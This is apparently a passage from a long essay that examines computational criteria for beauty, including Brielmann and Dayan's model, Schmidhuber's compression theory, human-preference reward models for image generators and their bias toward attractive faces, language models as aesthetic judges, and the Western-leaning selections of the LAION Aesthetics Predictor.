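Brielmann and Dayan tested the model on data from Tinio and Leder (2009), who heavily familiarised people with some patterns and then asked them to rate the beauty of simple and complex patterns, some of them symmetric, from 1 to 7. In the slides, Brielmann and Dayan place the complex, simple symmetric and simple asymmetric patterns at different points along a scale of features, and show that a simple version of the model can fit the average ratings. *Introducing a computational model of aesthetic value* (Brielmann and Dayan, 2021) reports that the simulations account for effects of exposure, complexity and symmetry.

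This shows that ease and learning could together produce such ratings. It is weaker evidence that they do, because only a few averages had to be fitted, and other theories might fit them as well. Luo and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation of how people form aesthetic judgements has to be compared with its alternatives as well as tested on its predictions.

A harder test is to predict one person's ratings. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, describes results in which the model predicted an individual's liking better than other people's ratings did. In one experiment, 59 people rated 55 pictures of dogs that a computer had made by blending other pictures. The model's predictions had a median correlation of 0.65 with a person's own ratings, compared with 0.01 for predictions from the group's averages. The order of the pictures also affected the ratings, as expected if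 people learn from each one. This is much better evidence for the model, but people rated how much they liked the dogs and weren't asked which ones were beautiful.

### One quantity for beauty and liking

The model has now used the same score to account for ratings of beauty in one data set and ratings of liking in another. This supports it as a theory of what people value, but makes it unsuitable for telling beauty from liking. Brielmann and Dayan don't claim that it can tell them apart. In their slides, they describe aesthetic value as fundamentally similar to other rewards, and in a later talk on the model, Brielmann equates it with "sensory appeal", the kind of appeal that decides whether someone likes an image or swipes it away.

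The equation has almost the same form as Daswani and Leike's measure of an agent's happiness, and only the meanings of *r* and *V* make it a formula for aesthetic value instead.

Adding a cut-off to this score, as in Brielmann and Pelli's threshold hypothesis, would not make it a criterion for beauty, because no cut-off can separate a contrast pair whose members have equal values of *A*.

Keeping the two parts separate would be more promising. In the example above, a tune with rhythm 1.6 has *r* = −1.28 and Δ*V* = +1.28, so its total is 0, the same as that of the tune she is used to. The familiar tune is effortless and teaches her nothing, whereas the tune with rhythm 1.6 is difficult and teaches her a lot. An agent that stored both numbers could tell the two tunes apart. It would still need labelled examples, or a better theory, to decide which combinations people find beautiful.

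### A useful timetable

Learning something can be rewarding even when it isn't beautiful. Suppose buses leave a stop at 7, 27 and 47 minutes past the hour for 20 hours a day. Someone who stores each of the 60 departures separately, as one of the day's 1,440 minutes, needs about 10.5 bits for each, or 630 bits in total. If she notices the pattern, she can store just the first hour, the last hour and the three minutes, in perhaps 50 bits. She saves about 580 bits, more than the listener saved on the piece of music, and her final description is also much shorter than the listener's.

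The saving of 580 bits does not depend on using the timetable to get to work, since a person who never took the bus would make the same progress. Schmidhuber could say that people like a timetable because it gets them to work, and exclude that as an external reward, but the progress would remain.

Schmidhuber could also accept that a neat timetable has a little beauty, and that it should be compared only with other timetables. This is reasonable, since people do admire tidy designs, but then the theory can identify the most elegant timetable without explaining why most people would call a piece of music beautiful and not the timetable. Schmidhuber may not mind, because he wants one principle to cover curiosity in general. He applies it to scientists, comedians, and his own grin as he learned to juggle.

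The timetable is just as much a problem for Brielmann and Dayan's model. A commuter expects to read many timetables, so learning how they work improves her predictions of what she will see. The feature in the numerical example could be the spacing of departures instead of the complexity of a rhythm. Brielmann and Dayan might reply that their model covers only sensory features, such as the look of the page, and not the information on it. But Starr points out that the model does not account for pleasures that are not primarily sensory, including much of the pleasure of literature. The same would apply to mathematical proofs.

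### A loved song for the hundredth time

The opposite counterexample is something beautiful from which the observer learns hardly anything. pierreavdb observes in *Toward a theory of aesthetic valence*, an essay on the pleasures of art, that a joke barely works the second or third time, whereas a good song can be as good at the hundredth hearing as at the first. By the hundredth hearing, a listener can predict every note.

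In Schmidhuber's terms, such a song is beautiful but no longer interesting. This does not explain why she plays it again, since his agents get no reward from beauty and would choose another song. If beauty is interestingness, as beim Graben proposes, the song is no longer beautiful.

Schmidhuber could reply that a listener who loves a familiar song may still be discovering things in it, such as a bass line she had never followed, or may have forgotten part of it since she last played it. Both explanations are plausible for a symphony or a complicated film, but less convincing for a three-minute pop song that she can sing from memory. She might also love the song because it reminds her of a first kiss, but Schmidhuber explicitly excludes that kind of pleasure from his account of beauty.

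Brielmann and Dayan's model does better here. In their slides, they say a theory must explain why people choose the same experiences over and over. When learning stops, Δ*V* falls to 0 but *r* is at its highest, so a familiar song keeps some value. But the hum of a fridge also keeps some value, and if a person can predict both perfectly, the model doesn't assign the song a higher value.

Adding up all the bits an observer has ever saved on each object might distinguish the song from the hum, but it would again rank the timetable above the music. The observer saved 410 bits on the piece of music in the earlier example and 580 on the timetable, while the hum was simple from the start. Using the total would fit pierreavdb's view that the value of art accumulates over the whole encounter instead of lying in its best moment.

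It isn't certain that listeners tire of a song because they run out of things to learn. *Simple Aesthetic Sense and Addiction Emerge in Neural Relations of Cost-Benefit Decision in Foraging*, which describes a simulated foraging animal, suggests that a reward circuit may respond less to a pleasure that comes too often. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have listeners avoid a song for a month, then test their memory of it and how much they enjoy it. If they remember every note but enjoy it more than before the break, the circuit had probably been responding less because they heard the song too often. If they enjoy it more only when they have forgotten parts of it, learning is the better explanation.

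### Candy

Schmidhuber's theory handles candy better than the criteria that score pleasure. He splits an agent's reward into two parts, $r = r_{\text{ext}} + r_{\text{int}}$, where $r_{\text{ext}}$ comes from outside the part of the agent that learns and chooses, and $r_{\text{int}}$ comes from compression progress. He excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day from what he means by beauty, though some people might call the bath beautiful because it brings the body to the temperature it needs. The sweetness of candy and relief from pain would go into $r_{\text{ext}}$ for the same reason.

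The agent can tell the pleasure of sugar from the pleasure of learning if an engineer stores the two as separate numbers, but only because the designer decided in advance which rewards count as external. In people, these pleasures seem to share many of the same mechanisms, and nobody has found a marker that distinguishes them. The split would also make the agent disagree with the people who called candy beautiful because of a childhood memory, which is a drawback if its job is to predict what people say.

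The split doesn't entirely exclude candy either, because its taste is information as well as a reward. A new flavour gives the eater something to learn, so it might produce a little $r_{\text{int}}$. In Brielmann and Dayan's model, a familiar flavour would have a high *r* because it is easy to predict, and so would a familiar bitter medicine. Starr notes that the model mainly described pleasure in sights and sounds, so these cases lie outside its intended range, but an agent that had to judge every kind of pleasure would encounter them.

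### Learning that people don't notice

In the survey by Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli, reports of learning something were associated with finding songs beautiful, but not consistently with finding pictures beautiful. If beauty depends on learning, one might expect the association for both.

In Schmidhuber's theory, a viewer may discover a regularity subconsciously and feel the reward without being able to say which of her memories has become easier to compress. This is believable, since people learn the grammar of their first language without being able to state it. But if we can dismiss every report that conflicts with a theory, the theory needs evidence other than reports.

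Some support comes from music. Cheung and colleagues (2019) calculated how predictable the chords in pop songs were and asked people how pleasant they found them. Beim Graben and Starr both report that listeners especially enjoyed a surprising chord when the preceding chords had made them confident about what would come next. Starr explains that listeners can learn a lot from such a chord because it corrects a confident prediction. Yet they also enjoyed a predictable chord after an uncertain passage, perhaps because it resolved the uncertainty. Beim Graben can explain both results, because in his analogy either network can win a round and earn a reward. However, such a flexible explanation would be hard to refute, and the experiment measured pleasure, not beauty.

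The timing of pleasure is harder to reconcile with the idea that it follows the rate of learning. A viewer presumably learns most about a picture in the first few seconds, so her pleasure should peak early and decline. Brielmann and colleagues found that second-by-second ratings stayed level instead, and they say their findings constrain theories of this kind. They also mention that people can tell from three-quarters of a second of music whether they will like the whole piece. A defender could reply that viewers keep finding new details, or that a short excerpt is enough to recognise a style. But then viewers should learn different amounts from a glimpse and a long look, and the intensity of their pleasure hardly differed between the two.

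Schmidhuber proposed an experiment in which people would try to predict sequences with hidden patterns and rate how rewarding they found the task. If he is right, the ratings should be highest when the predictions are improving fastest. To test whether such improvement is a criterion for beauty, the experimenters should use both melodies and bus departure times, matched in how quickly people learn them, and ask about beauty as well as reward. If people improve equally on both but call only the melodies beautiful, improvement alone is not enough to identify beauty.

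### Faces, proofs, sunsets and *The Scream*

Schmidhuber's best-known illustration is his own drawing of a woman's face, whose features lie on a simple geometric grid. He reports that some people find it beautiful, but that hundreds of earlier attempts to match a pretty face to a simple grid failed. The failures are at least as informative as the success, because they mean either that many simple faces are not pretty or that many pretty faces lack this kind of simplicity. His theory does predict that people will prefer faces like their own, because they see themselves in the mirror every day, and that typical faces will please. Like the fluency account, it covers prettiness but leaves out desire, which he would have to count as an external reward.

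The short proof fits his theory better than any other case, because it has a brief description and a reader who understands it makes sudden progress. A mathematician who has taught the proof for thirty years no longer makes progress by reading it, but may well find it as beautiful as ever, so the proof raises the same difficulty as the loved song.

Nearly every adult has seen many sunsets and learns very little from another one, so Schmidhuber's measure of progress would give it a low score, although people still stop to look. Brielmann and Dayan's model would give it a higher score because a typical sunset is easy to predict. By the same reasoning, an ordinary grey afternoon in a rainy city should score higher still, because it is even easier to predict.

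Both theories can explain why someone might value *The Scream* without finding its subject pleasant, since a viewer can learn from a frightening picture as well as from a cheerful one. She may notice, for instance, that the curves of the sky repeat those of the figure. But she would probably mention the figure's terror first, and a compressor that works only on lines and colours could save bits on the curves without representing the terror.

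## Learning the criterion from human ratings

Engineers who build image generators show people pictures, record which ones they choose, and train a reward model to predict the choices. They rarely use formulas like Birkhoff's or Schmidhuber's. If someone picks a portrait because he is attracted to the sitter, that choice trains the model in the same way as one based on the picture's beauty.

### From clicks to scores

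In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) describe how they built PickScore, a well-known reward model. On their website, users typed a prompt and received two generated images. They clicked the better image or declared a tie, a new image replaced the loser, and the comparisons continued until the user changed the prompt. The researchers trained PickScore on 583,747 of these comparisons, from 4,375 people.

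PickScore starts from CLIP, an existing network that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a caption that fits it. The score of an image *y* for a prompt *x* is

$$s(x, y) = T \, E_{\text{text}}(x) \cdot E_{\text{image}}(y)$$

The two *E*s are the lists, the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products, and *T* is a scaling factor that the network learns. The Bradley–Terry formula converts the scores of two images into predicted probabilities, $\hat{p}_1$ and $\hat{p}_2$. Training then reduces the penalty

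$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i \left( \log p_i - \log \hat{p}_i \right)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are 1 and 0 if the user chose the first image, and 0.5 each after a tie. After a clear choice, this is again the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen image. If the user declares a tie when one image's score leads by 1, the penalty is 0.120, and it would be 0 only if the two scores were equal.

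PickScore correctly predicted 70.5% of choices on new prompts, with half credit for some ties. Human experts scored 68.0%, so Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's performance superhuman. But the experts were the researchers' friends and coworkers, who had to guess a stranger's choice without knowing what the stranger had hoped to see.

*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used paid annotators instead of website users. The annotators ranked four to nine images for each of 8,878 prompts, which gave 136,892 pairs. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) had 9 to 19 people judge each new pair. Its model gives each image a bell curve of possible scores. If one image's curve is centred 1 point above another's, its chance of winning is 73% when both scores are certain, but only about 68% when both curves have a width of 1. This helps with hard comparisons, but it doesn't prevent scalar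 collapse, because the curve still describes uncertainty about a single quantity.

Ma and colleagues also show that the loss functions used to train PickScore and ImageReward are equivalent when there are no ties. The meaning of a score therefore depends less on the mathematics than on what the raters thought they were choosing.

### The question is part of the specification

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes the instruction on the Pick-a-Pic website: "Click the image you personally prefer." Ma and colleagues told their annotators to consider fine detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together, then "choose the one you prefer".

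Xu and colleagues gave much longer instructions. Their annotators rated how well each image matched its prompt, how free it was of errors, and how happy they would be to receive it from an AI assistant. The word "beautiful" appears only in the top grade for freedom from errors: "No image errors, beautiful and coordinated pictures". The instructions count a Spider-Man with more than two legs as an error, so an annotator who found such a picture beautiful had no way to record that. None of the three teams asked raters to distinguish a beautiful image from one that was merely pleasing.

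Xu and colleagues told annotators to treat an image as harmful if it caused psychological discomfort, and usually to give harmlessness more weight than a match with the prompt. Under these rules, an annotator would have to count the dread in *The Scream* against it. A Pick-a-Pic user who loved the painting could have clicked on it to choose it.

Ma and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each of these data sets. The version trained on Pick-a-Pic predicted 70.6% of Pick-a-Pic choices but only 61.0% of ImageReward choices. The version trained on ImageReward predicted 65.5% of ImageReward choices and 64.4% of Pick-a-Pic choices. The raters for the two data sets may therefore have used different standards, although they also saw different images. The final HPSv3 model learned from a mixture of about 1.5 million pairs, including 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic and 120,000 from ImageReward,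 so its score blends the answers to several questions.

Engineers also shape the criterion by deciding which answers to keep. Ma and colleagues filtered the pairs that their own annotators judged, keeping only those with a confidence level above 95%. This removes many careless answers, but it also removes pairs on which people's tastes differed.

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, 19 annotators spent an average of 5.7 seconds on a pair, and the fastest took less than one second. Such quick ratings leave little time for the slower interest that Bluehm distinguished from attraction.

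### Attractive faces and better pictures

Mannering and colleagues tested whether raters confuse the quality of a picture with the attractiveness of the face in it. In each of 20 rounds, 47 participants ranked four faces. They were told the faces were AI-generated, but half were photographs of real people. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone also rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

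The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set, since neither could contain a generator's mistakes. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked face from that of the higher-ranked one. If a participant placed a face she rated 70 above one she rated 50, the round counted as +20. They averaged these differences for each participant before running their tests, so that one person's many answers did not count as independent evidence.

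Under both instructions, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive. The *p*-value, which is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference. The effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (*p* = 0.028). Trustworthy-looking faces also tended to rank higher, though the evidence was weaker. Familiar faces did not clearly rank higher.

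The fidelity result looks like a mistake by the raters, because an attractive face doesn't make a photograph sharper. The aesthetic result is harder to judge, because someone who prefers a picture for its attractive face has answered the question honestly, and a face can be both beautiful and desirable. Participants didn't rate beauty separately, so we can't tell how much of the larger effect was due to attraction. But an engineer who replaces "quality" with "aesthetic" to get closer to beauty should worry that the new wording may also increase the influence of attraction.

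The study's participants rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so they may have given higher ratings to the faces they had already favoured. The comparison between the two wordings of the instructions also needs repeating, because only 47 people were divided between them. Participants who took longer showed less preference for attractive faces, but this trend could easily be due to chance.

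Such preferences could affect the public leaderboards that compare image generators. Users choose between two pictures, and the winning generator takes Elo rating points from the loser, as in chess. Mannering and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations using their participants' choices. When the generated faces were more attractive than the real ones, they finished about 124 points ahead, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about two-thirds of the time. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only about 12 points.

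Mannering and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they infer that attractiveness largely decides the winner, whether or not the image is real. The average gap in attractiveness was 34 points in the first contest and only 10 in the second, and the less attractive generated faces still narrowly won the second contest under the fidelity instruction. But the simulations show that a company could raise its rank on such a leaderboard by making its faces more attractive. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the contests to demonstrate this weakness and did not measure how far it distorts any real leaderboard.

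### What the reward models learned

To test whether reward models had learned the same preference, Mannering and colleagues used software to strengthen or weaken 40 attributes, such as "attractive", "chubby" or "bushy eyebrows", in photographs of 100 faces. They made four versions of each face for each attribute, 16,000 images in all, and scored them with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how strongly the attractiveness edits correlated with the scores of five preference models, including MPS and HPSv2.1, a predecessor of HPSv3.

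| Preference model | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |

Attractiveness was not among the five attributes most strongly correlated with the scores of CLIP, the network PickScore was built from. This suggests that PickScore learned its preference for attractiveness from people's choices. Of the five models, ImageReward had the weakest correlation with attractiveness, and the correlation disappeared when Mannering and colleagues used captions that described each picture. They suggest this may be because Xu and colleagues emphasized errors and accuracy. This is plausible, but ImageReward also has a different underlying network and learned from trained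 annotators.

Software that makes a face more attractive may also change other things, such as skin smoothness. Mannering and colleagues therefore also scored unedited photographs with HPSv3. The scores correlated at 0.35 with human attractiveness labels in each of two data sets. This is a weaker result than the one from edited photographs, but side effects of editing can't explain it.

Mannering and colleagues then used a reward model to improve images. An image generator typically starts from random noise, and a method called ReNO adjusts this noise step by step to raise the finished picture's score. They gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and ran 20 steps with HPSv2.1 as the reward. A separate network estimated the faces' attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. The faces averaged 0.15 before optimisation, so PixArt-α was following the prompt. Afterwards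 they averaged 0.87, and the HPSv2.1 score had risen from 0.284 to 0.348. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, average attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

HPSv2.1 receives both the prompt and the image and should penalise a mismatch, but here it gave higher scores to pictures that showed the opposite of what the prompt described. This is bad for anyone who wants an illustration of an ordinary-looking character. Its score is also a poor criterion for beauty, since painters have long made beautiful portraits of plain people.

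### Subtracting attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the scores. They want a score to depend on attractiveness only if the prompt mentions it. For other prompts, they replace the original score *S* with

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

where *A* is the face's predicted attractiveness. If $\beta_0$ is −2, for example, a face with an *A* of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and a face with an *A* of 0.2 loses only 0.4. (The constant $\beta_1$ shifts all the scores equally.) They choose the two βs by minimising

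$$\mathcal{L} = \| S - \hat{S} \|^2 + \lambda \, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second contains the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which measures how much knowing one helps in guessing the other and is zero if they are independent. λ determines how far the scores may move to reduce the mutual information.

They fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each generator and tested it on another 9,000. For HPSv3 and images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correction reduced the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four reward models and five generators, no correlation was larger than 0.11 after the correction.

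This works well for one known problem, but it needs a value for *A*. Someone had to suspect that attractiveness was distorting the scores, find data in which people had rated it, and train a network to predict those ratings. That network classified faces as attractive or unattractive with 81% accuracy. Any attractiveness it misses can stay in the score, and Mannering and colleagues' test would miss it too, because they checked the correction with the same network.

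Other pleasures would need their own measurements. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, also used ReNO and found that optimising for PickScore made images more sexual. The rate of images that a classifier flagged as unsafe for work rose by an average of 19% for female subjects and 7% for male ones. Correcting for pretty faces would not necessarily prevent this, because a picture can be sexual without showing an unusually attractive face. An engineer might also have to measure cuteness, or how delicious the food in a picture looks. The corrected score would still measure liking, and would exclude only the pleasures that someone had thought to list.

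If many attractive faces are also beautiful, using subtraction to make the score independent of attractiveness also removes some of the credit for beauty. Engineers again need contrast pairs to avoid this.

### Asking for several ratings

Raters can also keep different judgements separate from the start. For *Z-Reward* (2026), annotators scored each image on realism, aesthetics, physical plausibility and how well it matched the prompt, using a written scale with half-point steps. *KnowVis* (2026) separates aesthetics, which it defines as visual appeal and coherence, from image quality and overall satisfaction. With separate scores, a fine painting of a three-legged Spider-Man can score high on aesthetics and low on plausibility. But an attractive face also has visual appeal, so attraction can still raise the aesthetic score.

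*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) explains how a single overall score can create disagreements that aren't real. Suppose two experts agree that a painting deserves 5 for technique and 2 for mood. If technique makes up 80% of one expert's overall score and 20% of the other's, they give the painting 4.4 and 2.6 respectively. Experts in the study therefore scored brushwork, colour, composition, conception and overall quality separately, using definitions from traditional Chinese painting theory. Two raters could similarly agree about how beautiful and how pleasant two pictures are, yet prefer different ones.

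An engineer who wants to separate beauty from pleasure should ask raters about those two specifically. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* uses an earlier experiment that came close to this by having more than 500 people rate the beauty and valence of images. Its comparison covers 347 of them. An engineer could search such data for images with the same valence but different beauty, but the valence ratings would be open to the same doubt as those for the tornado photograph.

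### Language models as judges of beauty

Collecting several human ratings for every image is expensive, so some researchers get ratings from language models that can take images as input. These models can also apply criteria written in ordinary words. For *PortraitAes* (2026), experts wrote 22 criteria under six headings, along with rules for nine kinds of portrait. A language model scores each portrait under each heading, and a fixed rule combines the scores, so a person can see which headings led to a bad result.

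This approach avoids part of Sibley's argument against lists of features. Experts can put the word "graceful" in the instructions instead of translating it into curves and colours, but they still have to check that the model applies it as a careful viewer would.

Written criteria can still leave out the question of beauty. In *Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (2025), the prompt asks for an "overall rating on the aesthetic", from very poor to excellent quality. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a model that writes its own criteria for each prompt, weights them and adds up the scores. Listing the criteria makes the result easier to inspect, but the result is again one number, based on criteria the model chose.

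*Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot* (2025) sensibly compares only works with the same content and style, such as students' drawings of vases in the same technique, since comparing the *Mona Lisa* with *Guernica* is much harder. But this method doesn't help an agent decide whether a piece of music is beautiful and a candy merely nice.

Language models can predict average ratings well. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's ratings of the valence (pleasantness) of photographs correlated at 0.89 with people's, though the photographs and ratings were public and could have been in its training data. If the result holds for new images, engineers could use a model's ratings to find pictures that are equally pleasant.

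*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compares four commercial models with 2,513 people. The models ranked faces in much the same order as people did, but gave them higher ratings within a narrower range. A company that sells beauty advice ran the study, which has not yet been peer reviewed. The study measured attractiveness, so it does not show whether the models can tell a beautiful face from a desirable one.

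Some evidence suggests that AI models are unreliable substitutes for human raters. *Interoceptive Divergence* tested three leading models of mid-2025, which rated images about 1.3 to 1.4 points more beautiful than people did on a nine-point scale. Craving had little relation to beauty in people's ratings, but the two were strongly negatively correlated in GPT-4o's ratings and strongly positively correlated in those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Replacing one model with another could therefore reverse the relation between craving and beauty, even with the same instructions. GPT-4o and Gemini also often listed relief among the main feelings that a picture evoked, whereas people most often reported amusement, calmness and interest.

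In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, people and GPT-4o rated liking and aesthetics separately. GPT-4o agreed with people more closely on all five qualities when its prompt included extra guidance, but liking ranked second and aesthetics last. Guidance may therefore help a model less with aesthetic judgements than with predicting what people like.

Newer models also disagree with older ones. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) had language models choose the more useful of two critiques of a photograph, one by a person and one by a model. GPT-4o chose the model's critique in 88.7% of pairs, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 51.3%. The models were judging usefulness, but their judgements of beauty could differ in the same way, so engineers should report which model did the judging as carefully as the question it was asked.

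PickScore has no input for the taste of candy or the idea behind a proof, but a language model can work from a description of either. An engineer could ask it whether someone who gets no pleasure from the candy, or from the proof, is missing something or has different tastes. This comes closer to Kant's distinction than asking which picture people prefer. But the model's training data probably include many opinions about *The Scream*, sunsets and famous proofs, and it could give good answers by repeating them, so the engineer should use objects that nobody has written about.

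## How one culture's taste enters the criterion

A reward model learns the taste of the people who rated its examples. One culture's taste can enter through the word used in the rating question, the items people rate, the choice of raters, and the way engineers combine the answers. Criteria that need no ratings can also favor one culture. In Schmidhuber's theory, beauty depends on how well the observer can compress something using what it already knows, and a program that has heard only pop songs will compress an Indian raga poorly.

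### The word in the question

Kant used the German word *schön* to distinguish the beautiful from the agreeable, but German speakers now also use it to wish each other a nice weekend. The ancient Greek *kalon* covered noble actions as well as handsome bodies, and the Navajo *hózhó* covers harmony, order and health as well as beauty. The Chinese *měi* is especially awkward for an agent that has to tell beauty from the pleasure of eating. A dictionary from about AD 100 defines it as "sweet", and the modern word for fine food, *měishí*, combines it with the word for eating.

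Suppose researchers repeated the candy experiment in Beijing with *měi* in place of "beautiful", and 60% of participants answered "definitely yes" instead of 37%. Candy might move people in Beijing more, or *měi* might have a broader meaning than "beautiful". To find out, the researchers would have to ask speakers of both languages to apply their own word to the same list of things, including some that are pleasant in other ways. They could also ask whether people who disagree are mistaken, a question that uses neither word. The survey by Brielmann, Nuzzo and Pelli can't distinguish between the two explanations because all its participants answered in English.

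Translation may matter less to language models. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), six models rated pictures of American and Chinese food, fashion and architecture. Switching the instructions from English to Chinese changed the correlation between the models' ratings and people's by less than 0.06. But the models rated qualities such as how desirable a scene was, so the result is only weak evidence about translating words for beauty.

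### The pictures people rate

Most databases for research on image aesthetics contain far more beautiful pictures than ugly ones, according to *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025). This narrows the range of ratings and can hide correlations between a picture's features and its beauty. A different choice of pictures reveals some correlations and reverses others.

Selecting which pictures to post can create a correlation between unrelated qualities. Suppose half of all photographs are colourful, half are well composed, and the two qualities are unrelated. Photographers post a picture only if it has at least one of them. Every drab picture online is then well composed, but only half of the colourful ones are. A network trained on these pictures would learn that drabness is a sign of good composition, although this is true only of the posted pictures. Photographers elsewhere might post by a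 different rule, and a network trained on their pictures would then learn something else.

Lee and colleagues tried to control the selection of pictures by using pairs that differed only in cultural setting, such as an American and a Chinese version of a celebratory meal. They made all the pictures with one image generator, which avoids differences in lighting and photographic skill but makes the depiction of a Chinese celebration depend on that generator. They repeated the comparison with 30 pairs of real photographs and found a weaker version of the same pattern.

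### Who taught the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor

The best-documented case of a small group's taste spreading through a criterion is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that scores pictures for aesthetic quality. Christoph Schuhmann, a German school teacher, made it for LAION, the non-profit organisation he founded to produce open data for AI. LAION used the predictor to select about 1.2 billion captioned images from the web, and Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on them. Researchers also use the predictor to judge generated pictures.

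*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) uses code, documentation and an unlisted video to reconstruct how Schuhmann built the LAION Aesthetics Predictor (LAP). LAP is a small network, trained on three collections of rated pictures, that predicts an image's rating from its CLIP embedding.

| Collection | Images | Average ratings per image | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
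| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

At least half of the images in each of the two smaller collections have a rating from only one person. In Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87% of the ratings. Its documentation warns that the volunteers mostly came from rich Western countries and that their taste would lean towards fantasy and the "nerdy".

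LAION described the resulting score as a prediction of people's answers to "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" That question is about liking, so the score has the same weakness as most preference data, despite having "aesthetics" in its name. In the contest votes, members of the site instead judged how good a photograph was for a set theme. The researchers who collected the votes found that photographs for unpleasant themes, such as fear, tended to get lower marks. A network trained on the marks without the themes can therefore learn to rate frightening pictures low.

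Schuhmann chose LAP's design by looking at the results, and decided how to combine the collections according to what he called his "subjective taste". Taylor and colleagues conclude that he designed LAP to his own taste alone. This fairly describes how he chose between versions, but about 60% of the training images came with about 200 votes each from other people. He also encouraged others to try larger data sets and better designs. By January 2026, LAION had not released a replacement.

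### What the predictor selected from a museum

To find out which art LAP scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on 249,351 images of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 images scored at least 6.5, a threshold that computer vision researchers often use for high quality. The table gives the results for ten of the museum's nineteen departments.

| Department | Images | Scored 6.5 or more | Median score |
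|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 | 5.73 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 15 | 5.40 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 | 4.93 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 49 | 4.86 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 | 4.72 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 | 4.71 |
| Medieval Art | 6,887 | 0 | 4.70 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 0 | 4.65 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 | 4.56 |
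| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 0 | 4.29 |

No work from the African, Islamic or Egyptian collections passed. Taylor and colleagues take this as evidence of an "imperial gaze" that judges all art by white, Western taste. They also mention that LAP may instead favour flat pictures of recognisable things, and their figures support this explanation better than they acknowledge. The median score is 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts and 4.71 for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. Greek and Roman art, which Europeans long treated as the model of beauty, has the lowest median in the museum. If LAP simply favoured the West, European sculpture and Greek and Roman art should have scored much higher.

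The 60 successes in Asian Art fit this explanation too. Of the 177 images, 60 are Japanese woodblock prints, probably the same 60 that passed. Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for their landscapes, made 55 of the images that passed. Taylor and colleagues suggest that Japanese prints do well because Western artists have long been fascinated by them. This may be true, but if both low and high scores for non-Western art count as signs of Western taste, it is hard to see what score would count against the theory.

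A preference for flat, realistic pictures still puts cultures whose finest work is in carving, textiles or calligraphy at a disadvantage. Comparing Persian miniatures from the Islamic collection with European paintings of similar subjects could help separate the two explanations. If the miniatures still scored lower, a preference for flat, figurative pictures would not fully explain the gap.

LAP is also selective within Western art. Taylor and colleagues tested it on 81,444 works from the online encyclopedia WikiArt, mostly by Western artists active between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. Cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the works and 73% of those that passed. LAP accepted 208 of the 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris streets, but only one of Picasso's 762 and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. Many people in Paris or New York would disagree with these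 results, so "Western taste" is too broad a name for what LAP selects.

The captions of the images LAION had selected from the web complicate the pattern further. Images whose captions mention women were more likely than average to reach 6.5, which recalls the reward models' preference for attractive faces, while those whose captions mention men or gay people were less likely to. Captions that mention Asian or African people were more common among the high scorers than captions that mention Europeans. But caption writers often don't mention that someone is white, as Taylor and colleagues point out, so this comparison doesn't show that LAP scores pictures of Asians and Africans higher. LAION had also kept only images with English captions, so a photograph captioned in Swahili would have been excluded.

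### What an average hides

Suppose 60 out of 100 people rate a picture 10 and the other 40 rate it 1. Its average of 6.4 misses the threshold of 6.5, while a picture that everyone rates 7 passes. The researchers who collected the contest votes kept the full spread of ratings for each photograph, and found that the photographs people disagreed about most tended to be unconventional. LAP was trained only on the averages, so it could not distinguish a picture that divides people from one that everybody finds passable.

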